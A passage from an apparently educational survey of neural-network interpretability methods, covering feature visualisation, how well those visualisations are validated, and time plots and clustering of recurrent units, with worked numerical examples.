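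A single unit may also not be the right thing to label. Researchers can instead take a random weighted combination of units in a layer and collect the images that excite it. According to Olah and colleagues, one early study found that such combinations seemed just as meaningful as single units, while a later study found single units to be interpretable more often. In their own experience, random combinations often look interpretable, but less often than single units do. A coherent set of top images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and an argument that a unit is special also needs a comparison with some random combinations from the same layer.

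### SIEVE: proposing a concept and testing it

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) label units automatically and test each label. They apply their procedure, SIEVE, to the second-to-last layer of image classifiers, where units tend to respond to things people have words for.

Every unit has nine images that activate it most strongly, even if its activation barely varies. SIEVE therefore divides the unit's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation and keeps the unit only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which Ji and colleagues set at 10. A unit with a 99th percentile of 6 and a median of 0.3 passes with a ratio of 20, but it would fail if its median were 2, because the ratio would be 3. For each remaining unit, SIEVE takes the 20 images that activate it most strongly.

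To cluster the images, the method first crops each one to the region where the unit is most active, which removes much of the background. It then describes each crop by a list of features and repeatedly merges similar crops into clusters. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when crops are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster.

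To propose concepts for a unit, SIEVE uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each crop with a list of possible concepts. It averages the similarities over each cluster and keeps the two concepts with the highest averages, so a unit with three clusters gets up to six concepts.

SIEVE tests each concept by generating new images of it with a text-to-image model. It then calculates the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs did. For comparison, about 1% of the original photographs pass this threshold.

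For one unit in a ResNet-18, the procedure proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so Ji and colleagues rejected "small round beards". Both concepts came from images that strongly activated the unit, and those images alone would not have shown which concept was wrong.

On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method that used the same photographs and list of concepts. But SIEVE discards every concept with a below-average rate and then recalculates the average, which automatically raises it. Without this step, its average was 73%, which is a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's.

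The test checks whether images of a concept activate the unit, but not whether other images do too. A picture of a curly dense coat will probably contain a dog, so a unit that responds to dogs in general might also get a high rate. A stricter test would add images of smooth-coated dogs and curly wigs. The procedure also depends on the image generator. The average rate was 75% for a classifier trained on satellite photographs, which looked very different from the generated images, compared with 84% for a similar classifier trained on ordinary scenes.

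### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If a picture explains a unit, it should help people predict the unit's behaviour. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as

```
P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)
```

The second term is there because people may be able to guess correctly without any explanation.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well generated images and real photographs help people predict the activations of GoogLeNet channels. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to choose the one that activated it more. To help them choose, they were also shown nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine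 that activated it weakly, either generated with the 2017 method or real photographs.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% of the time with real ones. Without any images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with real images than with generated ones.

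In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with generated images and 91% with real ones. With only one strong image as a guide, the scores were 64% and 73%. Adding more images or weakly activating ones generally helped, so a figure with nine strong and nine weak examples is probably more useful than one with a single strong example. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it. The researchers also found no significant difference between channels picked because they looked interpretable and channels picked at random.

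One could object that the test favours real images because participants had to make predictions about real images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs, which seems right for most uses. But the result doesn't show which kind of image would be more helpful to someone who wants to know how a network will respond to an unusual input.

### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

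The main argument for generated images is that they separate what excites a channel from what appears alongside it. Asking participants to match whole photographs is a poor test of this, because a participant can choose the right photograph without knowing which part of it excites the channel.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore used a different task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, someone who understands it should choose the copy where the eyes are still visible.

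The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers and assigned each to one type of guide image, with data from 50 people for each type. People who saw generated images answered correctly 67% of the time. Those who saw real images, a mixture of real and generated images, or real images blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored between 66% and 67%. People who saw no guide images scored 60%.

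The generated images had a utility, as defined above, of about 7 percentage points. Some simple rules did nearly as well. Choosing the copy that left the main object most visible gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the one whose square covered the less varied part of the image. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since the two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers.

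| Experiment | Generated images | Real images | No guide images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | 72% | 91% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), part of the image hidden | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The margins of error in the last row were about 3 to 5 points, so a small advantage for generated images could have gone unnoticed. A fixed square may also cover only part of the feature, or cover other things too. However, the experiment does rule out, at least for this method and task, the large advantage one would expect if generated images isolated causes for viewers.

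Better pictures may help more, as the MACO study described earlier suggests for class units.

### Larger models and less extreme images

Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, because larger networks can divide their features among more units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with 767 units from nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

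More than 1,900 crowdworkers did the matching task from the 2020 study. With real images as a guide, they scored about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two most recent designs did slightly worse. Generated images helped less than real ones for every network where the researchers compared the two. Generated images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but real images were still much better.

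The 80% score may overstate how well people understood these units, because they were choosing between the photographs that activated each unit most and least in the entire dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with the same guide images but less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations.

Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With generated images as a guide, they were close to chance at that level, and the researchers did not test generated images at harder levels. With real images, scores kept falling as the photographs became less extreme. Units that were easy in the original test were not always easy in the harder ones. People who had learned from the most extreme images struggled with photographs only slightly further down the ranking, which is the best evidence that top-activating images leave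 out much of a unit's behaviour.

The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit had one group of strong responses and a separate group of weaker ones, the guide images might come from the first group and the test photographs from the second. They found no separate groups, as the activations formed a single peak with a smooth tail. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a polysemantic unit could respond to cats and cars with overlapping strengths, and its activations would also form a smooth tail.

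### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel instead had a computer do the matching task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly activating test photograph q₊ and the weakly activating one q₋. Let E₊ and E₋ be the strong and weak guide images, and let s be the average similarity between a test photograph and a set of guide images. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

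```
Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)
Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)
p  = σ(α × (Δ₊ − Δ₋))
```

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and α sets how far a given difference moves the result from 0.5. Suppose the strong photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong guide images and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak photograph has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ₊ = 0.3 and Δ₋ = −0.1, which differ by 0.4. If α were 5, p would be σ(5 × 0.4) = σ(2), or about 0.88. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks with different photographs.

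Across the units that people had already tested, the correlation between the machine and human scores was 0.80. Random variation in the human answers would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the machine score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then recruited 236 people to do the task. As predicted, people did better on the easy units than on randomly selected ones, and worse on the hard units.

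Without human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same relationship appeared within networks during training. The test photographs are again the most extreme ones, so a high score means that the images that activate a unit most strongly resemble one another and differ from those that activate it least. A high score doesn't show that anyone could predict how the unit responds to images between these extremes.

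*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they contain several distinct themes. It also describes user studies that compare such measures with human judgements. Units that score as clearest may still respond to something else at lower activations.

Participants in the studies of VITAL and EnergyDPS described earlier didn't have to predict activations, so the results don't show how these methods would have done in the experiments above.

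### Do generated and real images take the same route through the network?

We can't tell from human experiments whether a poor result comes from the picture or from the person looking at it. *Don't trust your eyes*, by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, introduces a check that needs no human judgement. If a generated picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, the network should process that picture much as it processes a photograph of a cat.

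They tested pictures of the class units in the last layer of Inception V1, generated with the 2017 method. For each layer, they compared the activations that two images produced, using Spearman's correlation. They did this for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph of a class and a generated picture for that class

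Call the average similarities s_same, s_diff and s_gen. To make layers comparable, the researchers scaled the results so that 1 means "as similar as photographs of the same class" and 0 means "as similar as photographs of different classes":

```
scaled similarity = (s_gen − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)
```

For example, if the three averages were 0.50, 0.20 and 0.23, the scaled similarity would be (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20), or 0.1. The generated picture would be only slightly more similar to a photograph of its class than an arbitrary photograph is.

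The scaled similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a generated cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat in those layers as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose in the last third. Other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The low values in the earliest layers are not very worrying by themselves, because those layers respond to colours and edges, and a generated picture can have odd colours and still show the right object. Low values in the middle layers are more worrying. Olah and colleagues had described units there as responding to parts of objects, so if a generated picture contains a cat's ear that matters to the network, the units for ears should respond to it roughly as they do to real ears. The higher similarity near the output is only limited reassurance, since the optimisation was designed to activate a unit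 there.

The researchers chose the last layer because each of its units represents a known class. A unit for "cat" should respond to cats, so photographs of cats are the obvious comparison. An inner channel has no such label. Its generated picture could be compared with the images that activate it most, but this would assume that those images represent the channel properly, which is part of what we want to find out. The result therefore applies directly only to pictures of classes. It gives some reason to doubt pictures of inner channels, but less for an edge detector in the second layer, because generating its picture involves far fewer layers where errors can arise.

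It also applies to only one method and one network. The evaluations of MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS measured other things, so they can't replace this check. VITAL might do well on it because it is designed to match activations inside the network to those from real images, but a good score would partly reflect that design.

Even passing this check would not prove that a generated image is reliable. Two images can produce similar activations in a layer even though different parts of those activations lead to the final result. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient.

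### Why the strongest and weakest inputs are not enough

The same researchers also asked whether a perfect visualisation would let someone predict a unit's activation on a new image. Such a visualisation would consist of the exact images that activate the unit most and least, along with both activations.

A much smaller case shows the difficulty. Let the input be a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, and consider two possible units:

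```
A(x) = x^10
B(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^10
```

Units A and B both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect visualisation would be identical for the two. But at x = 0.5, A is about 0.001 and B is about 0.999. Someone who has only the visualisation can't tell which unit it shows, so whatever activation they predict for x = 0.5 will be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of the units.

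The general argument has the same steps:

1. Scale the unit's activations so that they have a known minimum and maximum.
2. Someone who always predicts the midpoint can never be wrong by more than half the range.
3. Now take any other rule for turning a visualisation into predictions. For each unit, there is another possible unit with the same strongest input, the same weakest input and the same two activations, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.
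4. So no rule can guarantee a smaller error than always predicting the midpoint.

Geirhos and colleagues prove this for neural networks, including trained ones, and for several simpler kinds of function. They also prove that one can't reliably tell whether a new activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that activation always rises with brightness doesn't help, because this is true of both A and B.

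Even a simple weighted sum can be impossible to identify from the images that activate it most and least. With two pixels that each range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both weakest when both pixels are black and strongest when both are white. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1.

This depends on which inputs we allow. In the earlier two-pixel example, where every input had length 1, we could read the ratio of the weights, 3 to 4, from the optimum of (0.6, 0.8). So the extremes can be informative if we know enough about the unit and its inputs. Geirhos and colleagues find some guarantees of this kind, for instance if the activation is a straight-line function of a single input. If we know a sufficiently low limit on how quickly the activation can change, we can at least tell whether it is closer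 to the maximum or the minimum. None of these conditions describes an ordinary image classifier about which we know nothing else.

### How much should a worst-case result worry us?

The theorem shows that a misleading unit is always possible. It gives no estimate of how often training produces one, so such units could still be rare in practice.

The human experiments show that the extremes are usually informative. With generated images, people in the laboratory correctly matched extreme photographs 72% to 82% of the time, which would be very unlikely if trained units were as awkward as the theorem allows. But the theorem is mainly about the inputs between the extremes, and at the 99th percentile, generated images were almost useless to the participants. This is a reason to take the theoretical problem seriously, though it doesn't show that the units behave like A and B, since a better observer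 might have extracted more from the same images.

The theorem also assumes that the observer has only the two extremes, but anyone with access to the network can get more. A single measurement at x = 0.5 distinguishes A from B, and photographs from the middle of a channel's range serve the same purpose. These photographs can't cover every possible image, but they can cover the kinds someone plans to use the network on.

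Someone can also deliberately alter a network so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary photographs barely changes. Auditors examining a network they did not train should therefore not rely on its visualisations as evidence that the network is safe.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful. They advise using it to explore a network and then confirming the resulting ideas by other means. They also recommend always showing real images alongside the generated ones, though they note that someone can manipulate a network to make those misleading too. For the spotted channel at the start, the generated picture would be a good reason to suspect that the channel responds to spots. To support the claim, one would then show the network spotted dresses and plain-coated dogs, and record the channel's activations for both. Several tests of this kind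 agree for curve detectors, a group of channels discussed later.

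## Plotting the activity of recurrent cells over time

A convolutional channel produces one activation map for a photograph, whereas a recurrent unit takes a new value at every step of a sequence. The obvious way to study a recurrent unit is therefore to plot its value over time. The plot shows when the unit is active but not why, and the cause is hard to identify because several things change at once in most sequences.

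### Making the plot

1. Run the trained network on a sequence and save the cell state c, the hidden state h and the gates at every step.
2. Choose which of these to plot.
3. Keep the raw values or standardise them.
4. Plot one unit alongside its input, or all units as an activation heat map.
5. If there are many sequences, line them up on some event and average them.

In the earlier quotation example, h can drop to almost nothing while c still holds the information. In *LSTMVis*, a paper on a tool for exploring recurrent networks, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) report that cell states were easier to work with than hidden states. A cell state has no fixed limits, so Karpathy and colleagues plotted tanh(c), which always lies between −1 and 1. This flattens large values. If a cell counts down from 5 to 3, tanh(c) only moves from 0.9999 to 0.995, which is too little to see on the plot.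 The gates can help explain changes in c. A jump while the input gate is near 1 means the cell has just written something, and a slow decline while the input gate is near 0 means the stored value is leaking away.

Standardising subtracts a unit's average and divides by its standard deviation s:

```
z = (x − x̄) / s
```

Over four steps, one unit's activations might be −0.8, −0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and another's 0.50, 0.50, 0.52, 0.52. Standardisation turns both into −1, −1, 1, 1. This makes the second unit's change visible, which is useful if the next layer multiplies it by a large weight. But the reader can no longer see that the change was 80 times smaller, or that the second unit was positive throughout. If the average and standard deviation come from a single episode, a unit that barely changed during it will appear as a row of amplified noise.

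Plotting one unit's activity over the input makes it easy to see which part of the input the network was processing at each moment. But someone has to choose the unit, and they usually choose one that looks interesting. A heat map also shows the units with no readable pattern. Strobelt and colleagues tried heat maps and dropped them, partly because people judge position more accurately than colour, and partly because heat maps draw attention to neighbouring rows even though the order of the units is arbitrary. A later section covers reordering the rows by similarity or by the time of each unit's peak. They drew each unit as a line instead, but this became hard to analyse with more than about 500 units.

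To average N episodes around an event, let t_n be the step at which the event happens in episode n. The average activation k steps after the event is then

```
ā(k) = (1/N) × Σ h(t_n + k)
```

Averaging a unit's activity across episodes removes whatever differs between them. That helps if the differences are noise, but it misleads if the unit responds at varying times. For example, a unit might jump from 0 to 1 in a single step and stay there. If it jumps four, five, six, seven and eight steps after the event in five episodes, the average is 0.2 at step four, 0.4 at step five, and reaches 1 at step eight. The average rises gradually, although the unit's activity doesn't do so in any episode. A second heat map, with one unit's episodes as rows, would show the five sharp jumps.

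### The cells that Karpathy and colleagues found

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured each character by a cell's tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. The cell that tracked line length had a high value at the start of each line, which slowly fell until the next line break. In the code, some cells responded to comments or to the condition after an "if", and one became more active as the indentation grew deeper.

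The cell that tracked quotations stayed on throughout a quotation of about 230 characters. During training, the error signal reached back only 100 characters, so the network couldn't have learned directly from quotations that long. Karpathy and colleagues think the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

The LSTM's predictions also suggest that something in the network keeps track of the position in the line. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than a model that used only the previous 20 characters. The cell in the picture is a good candidate, but the prediction scores don't show that the network relies on that cell.

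Karpathy and colleagues don't say how many cells they could not interpret, so we can't tell from their examples how typical the interpretable ones are. Strobelt and colleagues later found that single units in text models were rarely meaningful, with a few exceptions such as units for quotes, brackets and commas. Single units were easier to interpret in an LSTM they trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a familiar chord progression and off when it resolved.

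Karpathy and colleagues also plotted how the gates behaved across the test text. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. Each point on the plot was a gate, with the share of time it was left-saturated on one axis and the share it was right-saturated on the other. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so their cells kept most of what they stored. No forget gate was left-saturated all the time, so no cell simply ignored its past. No output gate was always open or always shut either. Gates in the first layer mostly stayed between the two extremes, which the researchers struggled to explain.

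The plot covers every gate, so it is a useful complement to a few hand-picked cells. But the cutoff of 0.9 for counting a gate as right-saturated is low, and it groups together gates that retain values for very different lengths of time. A forget gate fixed at 0.9 keeps 35% of a stored value after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. To keep half the value for 230 characters without rewriting it, a cell would need a forget gate of about 0.997.

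### Selecting a pattern and searching for matches

If most single units are unreadable, it makes sense to look at sets of units. LSTMVis does this in two stages. In the first, the user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool lists every unit whose value stays at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can shorten the list by raising the threshold or by requiring the units to be below it on the word before or after the phrase.

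In the second stage, the tool searches the dataset for other stretches of text in which the same units are active. It ranks them by the number of units they share with the selection, and breaks ties by placing stretches with fewer extra active units first. For example, if the selection has units 2, 5 and 9, a stretch with 2, 5, 9 and 14 ranks above one with 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20, and both rank above one with only 2 and 5. The tool shows the top 50 matches and can colour them by grammatical label.

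Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, up to four levels deep. When they selected text at the fourth level, they found several units that were also on at that level elsewhere. They then used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", every match was also a noun phrase, and most began with different words. When they selected the start of a verb phrase, the matches were mainly verb phrases.

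A list of good matches can be misleading because noun phrases are common and some would appear by chance. The researchers therefore checked the idea outside the tool by computing the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled collection, then projecting these sets onto two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase fell largely into separate regions. This is much stronger evidence than the matches because it includes all the phrases, not just those that resembled the starting example.

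The threshold treats a unit at −0.9 as off, just like a unit at 0, so the search ignores any information that a unit stores as a strongly negative value.

### Feeding a cell a known signal

Natural sequences rarely change one thing at a time. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) avoid this problem in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* by borrowing a method from engineering. They take a single cell out of a trained LSTM, keep its own input and recurrent weights, and feed it two simple signals. One is a step, which is 0 for the first half of the test and 1 for the second, and the other is a sine wave.

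The response to the step shows how far the output moves and how long it takes to settle near its final value, with 90% as the threshold. For example, a much simpler cell might move a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards its input at each time step. It would need 4 time steps to cover 90% of the distance if the fraction were a half, and 11 if it were a fifth. The response to the sine wave shows how strongly the cell responds to a repeating input, whether its output rises and falls with the input or against it, and whether it changes the frequency.

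In one experiment, a 64-cell LSTM received images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. The researchers sorted its heat map by the settling times measured on the isolated cells. On an image of a 6, the fast cells at the top reacted almost immediately and the slow ones further down reacted later. The cells' responses to artificial signals therefore gave some indication of how they behaved inside the network, at least for that digit. In separate tests, silencing cells with strong responses tended to do more damage than silencing others, most clearly in a network for digits and one for carbon dioxide levels.

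The method's weakness is that it tests each cell in isolation. In a working LSTM, every gate depends on the hidden states of all the cells in the layer, so a cell that responds slowly alone might switch at once when another cell opens its input gate. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that simple signals can't capture everything an LSTM does.

### DRLViz and the green armour

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes a tool for studying game-playing agents that have a memory. The main example is an agent in a 3D maze based on the game Doom. The agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, and touching the wrong item kills it. It sees only what is in front of it, so it has to remember which items it already has.

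Three convolutional layers process each frame, and a GRU with 128 units is the memory. An episode lasts up to 525 steps, so a full heat map shows 67,200 values. Orange marks positive values, blue negative ones, and grey those close to zero. Jaunet and colleagues kept the raw values because a unit's positive and negative states might mean different things. Below the heat map, the tool plots the agent's action probabilities and facts from the game, such as whether an item is in view, on the same time axis.

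Users can sort the rows in several ways. The table shows four of them, using made-up units over six steps. Unit A stays at 0.9. Unit B is 0 for three steps and 0.9 for the next three. Unit C alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, and unit D stays at 0.

| Sorting | Calculation for each unit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Sum of the values, ignoring their signs | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
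| Change | Sum of the differences between neighbouring steps | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Stable | As for change, but smallest first | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Similar | Difference between the average in a chosen interval (here the last three steps) and the average outside it | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

A researcher might hope to find a unit like B, which switches on once and stays on, like a flag. Sorting by activation puts A above B, although A's value is constant and carries no information about what happened in the episode. Sorting by change puts C first, and sorting by stability puts A and D first. The last method is the only one that puts B first, and it does so only because the interval happens to begin when B switches.

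Jaunet and colleagues describe the units with the highest activation as those most involved in decisions. As a partial check, they trained an agent with 512 memory units on an easier task and set the less active half to zero. The agent survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with its full memory. Many of those units were therefore unnecessary for that task. But without results for a randomly chosen half, we don't know whether sorting by activation identified the unnecessary units or whether zeroing almost any half would have had a similar effect.

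Three experts then used the tool on recorded episodes for about 35 minutes each. The first had designed both the agent and its task. He looked at the period after the agent picked up the health pack and found two units that were blue during it and grey for most of the rest of the episode. He concluded that they might record that the agent had the health pack and should look for the sphere. However, both had become active four steps before the pickup, which would fit a response to approaching the health pack about as well.

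The second expert found a unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected both the health pack and the red armour. He interpreted the unit as a flag for having seen the health pack. He also noticed that the memory did not visibly change when the agent passed the sphere too early, but it did when the agent met the sphere again at the right time.

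The third expert provides the most useful case. He found a unit that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode. It looked like a flag for "green armour seen". Then he opened other episodes:

| Episode | What the agent could see at the start | The unit |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red armour, but not green | Blue, then orange once green came into view |
| Another | No armour | Grey |
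| Another | Green armour | Orange throughout |

The unit was blue at the start of one of the first two episodes and grey at the start of the other. It should have looked the same in both if it only recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour, so the red armour seemed to matter too. The expert decided that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen either armour. But it also stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour and still had the red one in view, so he added that it recorded the collection of the green armour.

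This revised reading is uncertain too, because the episodes would also fit a unit that goes negative when the agent sees the red armour first and positive once it has seen the green one. An episode that starts with no armour in view, followed by the red one alone, would help test this alternative. A plot of absolute values could have hidden the problem, because blue and orange would have looked the same.

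Jaunet and colleagues describe the experts' findings as hints for further study. The tool compares episodes one at a time, and they had planned but not yet added a way to align episodes to events such as a pickup.

### Two agents that keep time

Time itself is one of the hardest things to rule out, because it passes in every sequence. Two studies trained agents to measure it.

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, showed an agent two flashes between 10 and 100 frames apart. After the second flash, the agent had to wait the same length of time and then look at a target. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, rewarded an agent for marking every fourth frame of a video.

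| | Deverett and colleagues | Pednekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Measure an interval once, then reproduce it | Mark the same short interval repeatedly |
| What they recorded | Cell states of 128 LSTM units | Hidden states of 256 LSTM units |
| Main pattern | Rises until the second flash, then falls back | Repeats every four frames |

Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of the 128 units by its first principal component, the weighted combination of units that captures the most variation, and averaged this component separately for each interval. The average rose steadily from the first flash to the second, then fell, returning to its starting value when it was time to act. When they aligned the episodes to the second flash, the lines for longer intervals began falling from a higher point, as expected of a counter.

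The separate averages were essential because averaging episodes with different intervals together can produce a plateau that neither episode contains. For example, a counter might rise by 1 per frame and then fall by 1 per frame, in one episode with an interval of 20 frames and another with an interval of 60. Aligned to the first flash, the average of the two rises to 20, stays flat for 20 frames while one counter falls and the other rises, and then climbs to 30 before falling.

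Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent with no recurrent memory. It learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately, and its hidden units also tracked the interval. It kept time by moving its gaze along a fixed path after the first flash, so its gaze position showed how much time had passed. Someone who saw only the unit plots might have concluded that the agent had an internal clock. The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the starting point during the first interval, which makes it less likely that its counter depended on gaze position.

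However, an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights throughout training learned the task just as well, because the rest of the network could still adapt. Plotting the frozen LSTM's activity would help to show how much of the counter depended on training the LSTM's weights.

Pednekar and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to each unit's activity over time. Most hidden units peaked at 0.25 cycles per frame, or one cycle every four frames. The first principal component had the same period and accounted for 56% of the variation. The units with the largest output weights for marking a frame oscillated most strongly, and their activity peaked on the frames where the agent earned a reward.

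In another version of the task, nothing counted until a red frame appeared. Before the red frame, the oscillations were weaker and had other frequencies. The strong four-frame rhythm appeared after the red frame, wherever in the video that frame was, so the rhythm probably depends on the task. It also continued on a blank video, where the agent earned the maximum reward, so it wasn't a response to something in the images.

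The oscillations that Pednekar and colleagues contrast with the 2019 counter may be more similar to it than they look. A counter that reads 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starts again also repeats every four frames, and its strongest wave also has a frequency of 0.25. With only four values per cycle, it is hard to tell a smooth wave from a counter that resets. The tasks also differ, since one requires timing a single interval of varying length and the other requires timing the same interval repeatedly. Any unit that helps trigger an action on every fourth frame will also peak on every fourth frame, regardless of what keeps the time. The output weights suggest that these units influence the action, but Pednekar and colleagues report no ablation of them.

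### "Memory" and "event" units in a mechanics network

In *Non-linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction*, Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027) trained an LSTM to predict the average stress in a material with a hole in it as the material deforms. Beyond a certain load, some of the deformation becomes permanent, so the stress depends on the material's history as well as on its current shape. Each test sequence had about 100 steps, and the direction of loading changed around steps 25, 50 and 75.

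A heat map of the activity of the LSTM's 64 hidden units, averaged over all the test sequences, showed vertical bands at the changes of direction. Some units stayed active throughout, while others responded briefly at each change. The researchers suggested that the first group might be "memory" units, which record permanent deformation, and the second "event" units.

There is some evidence that the units respond to events in the loading. On a loading path twice as long, with eight segments instead of four, the heat map had eight bands. The evidence that units remember permanent deformation is weaker, because this deformation builds up as a sequence goes on, so a unit that tracked elapsed time could look much the same. In their analysis of the hidden states, Guevara Garban and colleagues did not compare individual units with the amount of permanent deformation, or silence any units to see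 how this affected the network. They also say that most units don't behave like the quantities engineers normally use to describe a material's history, and that their results don't establish what mixture of information the units hold.

Averaging blurs the activity less here than in the timing example because the direction changes at the same steps in every sequence, but it can still hide units. If a unit is at 0.8 when the material stretches one way and −0.8 when it stretches the other way, its average over equal numbers of both is 0, so it looks inactive. Plotting a few individual sequences would reveal its activity. To distinguish units that record permanent deformation from units that track elapsed time, one could run the network on sequences of the same length with loads too small to deform the material permanently. A unit that records permanent deformation should then stay near its starting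 value, while one that tracks time should not.

### A checklist for a time plot

1. Say whether the plot shows c, tanh(c), h or a gate, and print the colour scale. For standardised values, say which episodes supplied the average and standard deviation.
2. Write down what the unit seems to do, then look at episodes you have not used. Include some in which the event comes early, some in which it comes late and some in which it never comes.
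3. Run matched inputs without the event. For a quote cell, delete the quotation marks and keep the words. For a unit that seems to respond to an armour, replay the same view with the armour removed.
4. Check elapsed time. If a unit switches at step 40 whether the event happens at step 20 or step 60, it is not responding to the event.
5. Plot other things that change with the event, such as the agent's position, its gaze, its recent actions and its rewards. Slow signals often correlate by chance, so a similar shape in one episode is weak evidence.
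6. Show single episodes next to every average, and keep events of different lengths apart.
7. Make the same plot for a network with random weights.
8. Report how many units you examined and how many you could not interpret.

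## Grouping channels by how their activations correlate

When several rows of a heat map look alike, those units may belong together. Checking this by eye is impractical, because a layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs. Researchers therefore compute the correlation for every pair and let an algorithm form the groups:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the activations in a table, with one row per unit and one column per input. For a recurrent network, each column is a time step.
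2. Remove any unit whose activation never changes, since it has no defined correlation, and report how many there were.
3. Compute r for every pair of rows.
4. Turn each correlation into a distance, so that similar units are close together.
5. Run a clustering algorithm on the distances.
6. Decide how many clusters to keep.
7. Describe each cluster by looking at inputs that excite its units strongly, moderately and weakly.

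### Joining four channels by hand

Suppose four channels have these correlations:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Channel 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Channel 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Channel 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

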